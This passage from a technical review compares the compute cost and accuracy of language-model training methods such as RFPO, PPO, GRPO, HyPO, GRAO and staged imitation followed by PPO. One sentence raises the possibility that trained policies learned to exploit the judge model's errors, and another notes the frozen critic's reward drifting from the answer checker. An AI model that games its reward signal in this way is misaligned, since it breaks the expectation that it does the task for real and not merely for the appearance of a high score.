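The same training also produced the policy from which every later run started. Li and colleagues took that policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800. For a developer who needed the policy anyway, the critic would therefore add only 100 steps, or about 130 GPU-hours, and two later runs would save that much. This saving depends on the critic staying accurate during those runs. By step 300, the frozen reward was accepting 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points more responses than the checker, up from at most one point at the start. Using the checker for a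 random half of the responses kept the difference to 1.3 points, but this brings back the need for known answers.

RFPO's saving is also relative to PPO. GRPO has no critic, and these experiments already generated eight responses per prompt. Without the critic's update and forward pass, the measured PPO step would take about 393 seconds, less than RFPO's 421. GRPO should therefore be at least as fast per step as RFPO when a program can check answers with very little compute. Li and colleagues don't compare RFPO with GRPO trained on the checker's rewards.

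RFPO has a clearer advantage when responses are long, because the critic can score unfinished responses, while an answer checker has to wait for an answer. The table compares two limits on the length of training responses. Accuracy is the average over two competition tests and all evaluations during the first 300 steps.

| Method | Limit (tokens) | GPU-hours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,120 | 388 | 48.3 |
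| RFPO | 5,120 | 281 | 47.2–47.4 |
| PPO | 4,096 | 327 | 46.6 |
| RFPO | 4,096 | 264 | 47.6 |

At the lower limit, about half of RFPO's responses were unfinished, yet it did slightly better than PPO under the same limit and used 19% less GPU time. This approach fails when the limit is too low. Given two attempts at the same problem, one correct and one wrong, the critic identified the correct one 84% of the time after 4,096 tokens but only 60% after 1,024. With the critic's estimate as the reward under a 1,024-token limit, accuracy at full length fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

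All these tests had checkable answers. In preference training, the critic would learn from a reward model's scores, so it would inherit that model's errors and add its own. The critic could replace the reward model during training. In the earlier example, this would reduce PPO from 20PT to 12PT per response, the same as GRPO with an ordinary reward model.

### Keeping the ranking loss and sampling only for the penalty

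HyPO uses existing pairs for the DPO loss and fresh samples for the KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{existing pairs}) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier coverage example, the penalty would push policy B back towards the reference model, which the DPO loss alone doesn't do.

HyPO's samples need no labels or reward model. With one sample per prompt, generating it, running the reference model and updating the policy would add 10PT to DPO's 16PT, for a total of 26PT, roughly half of what online DPO needs with eight responses. But HyPO has to generate text, so it loses DPO's main advantage in elapsed time. It also gets no feedback on the new responses, which may be why Swamy and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind didn't fully close the gap to online training.

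### Adding a reference answer to the group

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Their method, Group Relative Alignment Optimization (GRAO), adds an existing good answer $y^\star$ to the policy's own group of $G$ responses. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\hat A_i\,\ell(y_i) + \beta \hat A_\star\,\ell(y^\star) + \lambda \hat A_i\big(\ell(y_i)-\ell(y^\star)\big)\Big]$$

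where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $\hat A_\star$ is the advantage of the existing answer. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of imitation and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

The benefit is clearest when every response in the group fails. A judge gives each response +1 if it is better than the existing answer, 0 for a tie and −1 if it is worse, so the existing answer itself scores 0. With eight responses and the existing answer normalised together, the advantages are:

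| The policy's eight responses | Their advantages | Advantage of the existing answer |
|---|---|---|
| All worse | −0.35 | +2.83 |
| Four better, four worse | +1.06 and −1.06 | 0 |
| All better | +0.35 | −2.83 |

GRPO learns nothing from the first or third case. GRAO imitates the existing answer when the policy can't match it and ignores that answer when the policy's responses are evenly split. In the third case, GRAO makes the existing answer less likely, which could be harmful if that answer is also good.

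The last term of the formula, which Wang and colleagues call an alignment regulariser, only changes the weights on the other two terms, because the advantages in the group add up to zero. With their settings, the weight on the policy's responses rises from 1 to 1.6 and the weight on the existing answer from 0.5 to 0.575. GRAO is therefore close to REINFORCE with group-relative advantages plus a weighted imitation loss.

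The researchers trained two models on helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the human-preferred responses as the existing answers. The scores measure how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the human-preferred one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | Moonlight-16B, helpful | Moonlight-16B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0 | 51.4 | 43.5 | 60.5 |
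| DPO | 57.8 | 61.9 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| PPO | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.4 | 71.0 |
| GRPO | 60.9 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 68.1 |
| GRAO | 64.6 | 68.0 | 70.8 | 76.8 |

GRAO scored 2 to 9 points higher than GRPO. DeepSeek-V3 both supplied the training rewards and judged the final responses. This makes GRAO's lead over DPO hard to interpret, because DPO did not train on those rewards. The comparison with GRPO is less affected because GRAO and GRPO both trained on them, although both could have learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's errors.

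Wang and colleagues also report that GRAO reached its best performance in half as many steps as PPO and GRPO. They don't give GPU-hours, but an extra update on one existing answer adds only about 6% to the computation of GRPO with eight responses. If the step count is accurate, GRAO would save close to half the computation. But it needs a good answer to every prompt. A preference dataset already contains a preferred response, but for new prompts someone has to write one or pay for a stronger model to generate it.

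### One formula for many methods

Cai proposes a more general objective, Generalized Reinforce Optimization (GRO), which gives each token's update two weights. One increases with the advantage of the response, as in reinforcement learning. The other shrinks as the policy learns to separate good responses from bad ones, as in DPO.

Existing methods mostly use one weight and simplify the other. RLOO uses the advantage and sets the second weight to 1. DPO uses the second weight but reduces the advantage to +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. GRO would use both in full, so a response would count more if it was much better than expected and the policy hadn't yet learned to favour it.

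One version of the first weight is $e^{\hat A/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a response with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37, so training still imitates the worse response, but less strongly. This version doesn't use PPO's ratio between new and old probabilities, and Cai suggests developers could use it to mix older examples with fresh ones.

If that worked, developers could generate fewer responses. The formula alone doesn't lower the cost, which still depends on where the responses come from and who scores them. Cai reports no experiments and invites other researchers to test the idea. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues' timing of DAR, but they trained only on fresh responses, so it doesn't test the mixture.

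### A cheaper stage first

Developers can also train in stages, using a method that needs less compute until it stops improving the model, then switching to reinforcement learning. By the earlier operation count, DPO takes 16PT per pair and GRPO takes 96PT per prompt. A DPO stage with as many pairs as GRPO has prompts would therefore add no compute overall if it shortened the GRPO stage by a sixth. If the developer also had to generate and score the pairs, the DPO stage would take 24PT per pair in total and would have to shorten the GRPO stage by a quarter.

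An earlier stage can also make reinforcement learning more productive, because more GRPO groups will contain both a success and a failure. With groups of eight, raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10% increases the share of such mixed groups from about 8% to 57%. But a first stage that makes the policy's responses too similar would reduce that share.

There is little theory about when one stage should end and the next begin. Wang and colleagues observe that developers still use trial and error to choose the order of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the amount of data for each and how many times to alternate between them.

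Li and colleagues describe a recipe that starts with imitation instead of DPO. The policy first learned from 45,000 written solutions and then trained with PPO. The table shows average accuracy on four tests. The 770 GPU-hours are an estimate, equal to the reported total minus the hours for the critic's last 100 steps.

| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Average response (tokens) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
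| Pretrained model | 16.4 | 950 | – |
| Imitation of written solutions | 35.5 | 8,719 | Not reported |
| 700 steps of PPO | 40.0 | 3,793 | About 770 |
| Another 300 steps of PPO | 41.8 | – | 388 |

Imitation produced 19 of the 25 points gained, although part of this may come from testing the pretrained model with a different prompt format. It also took less computation than PPO. The policy processed 90,000 solutions in the two passes that the researchers kept, at 6PT each, while the first 700 PPO steps processed about 461,000 responses at 18PT each. Even if the solutions were twice as long as the PPO responses, imitation would have taken about an eighth as much computation as those PPO steps. This estimate excludes producing the solutions.

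However, imitation increased the computation needed for the next stage. The policy's responses became nine times as long, and almost half reached the limit of 12,288 tokens in testing. During PPO, the policy then had to generate long responses while it learned to shorten them. Accuracy after the first stage is therefore an incomplete measure of that stage's value, because a slightly less accurate policy that writes shorter responses could take less computation to improve.

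Making several PPO updates from each batch could also save compute, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, 23 of the 29 runs that did this became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that made a single update. The runs also differed in their rewards, batch sizes and starting models, so the number of updates may not be the only cause. The final recipe used one update per batch, so the policy trained on each response only once.

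The PPO stages in this recipe used mathematics problems with known answers, so the results can't show how much reinforcement learning adds to a ranking stage when the goal is to satisfy people's preferences. *RRC* comes closer because it uses open-ended prompts, but it starts DPO and reinforcement learning from the same supervised model and never runs one after the other. A direct test would train with DPO first, switch to reinforcement learning at several points, and compare the policies after the same total computation.
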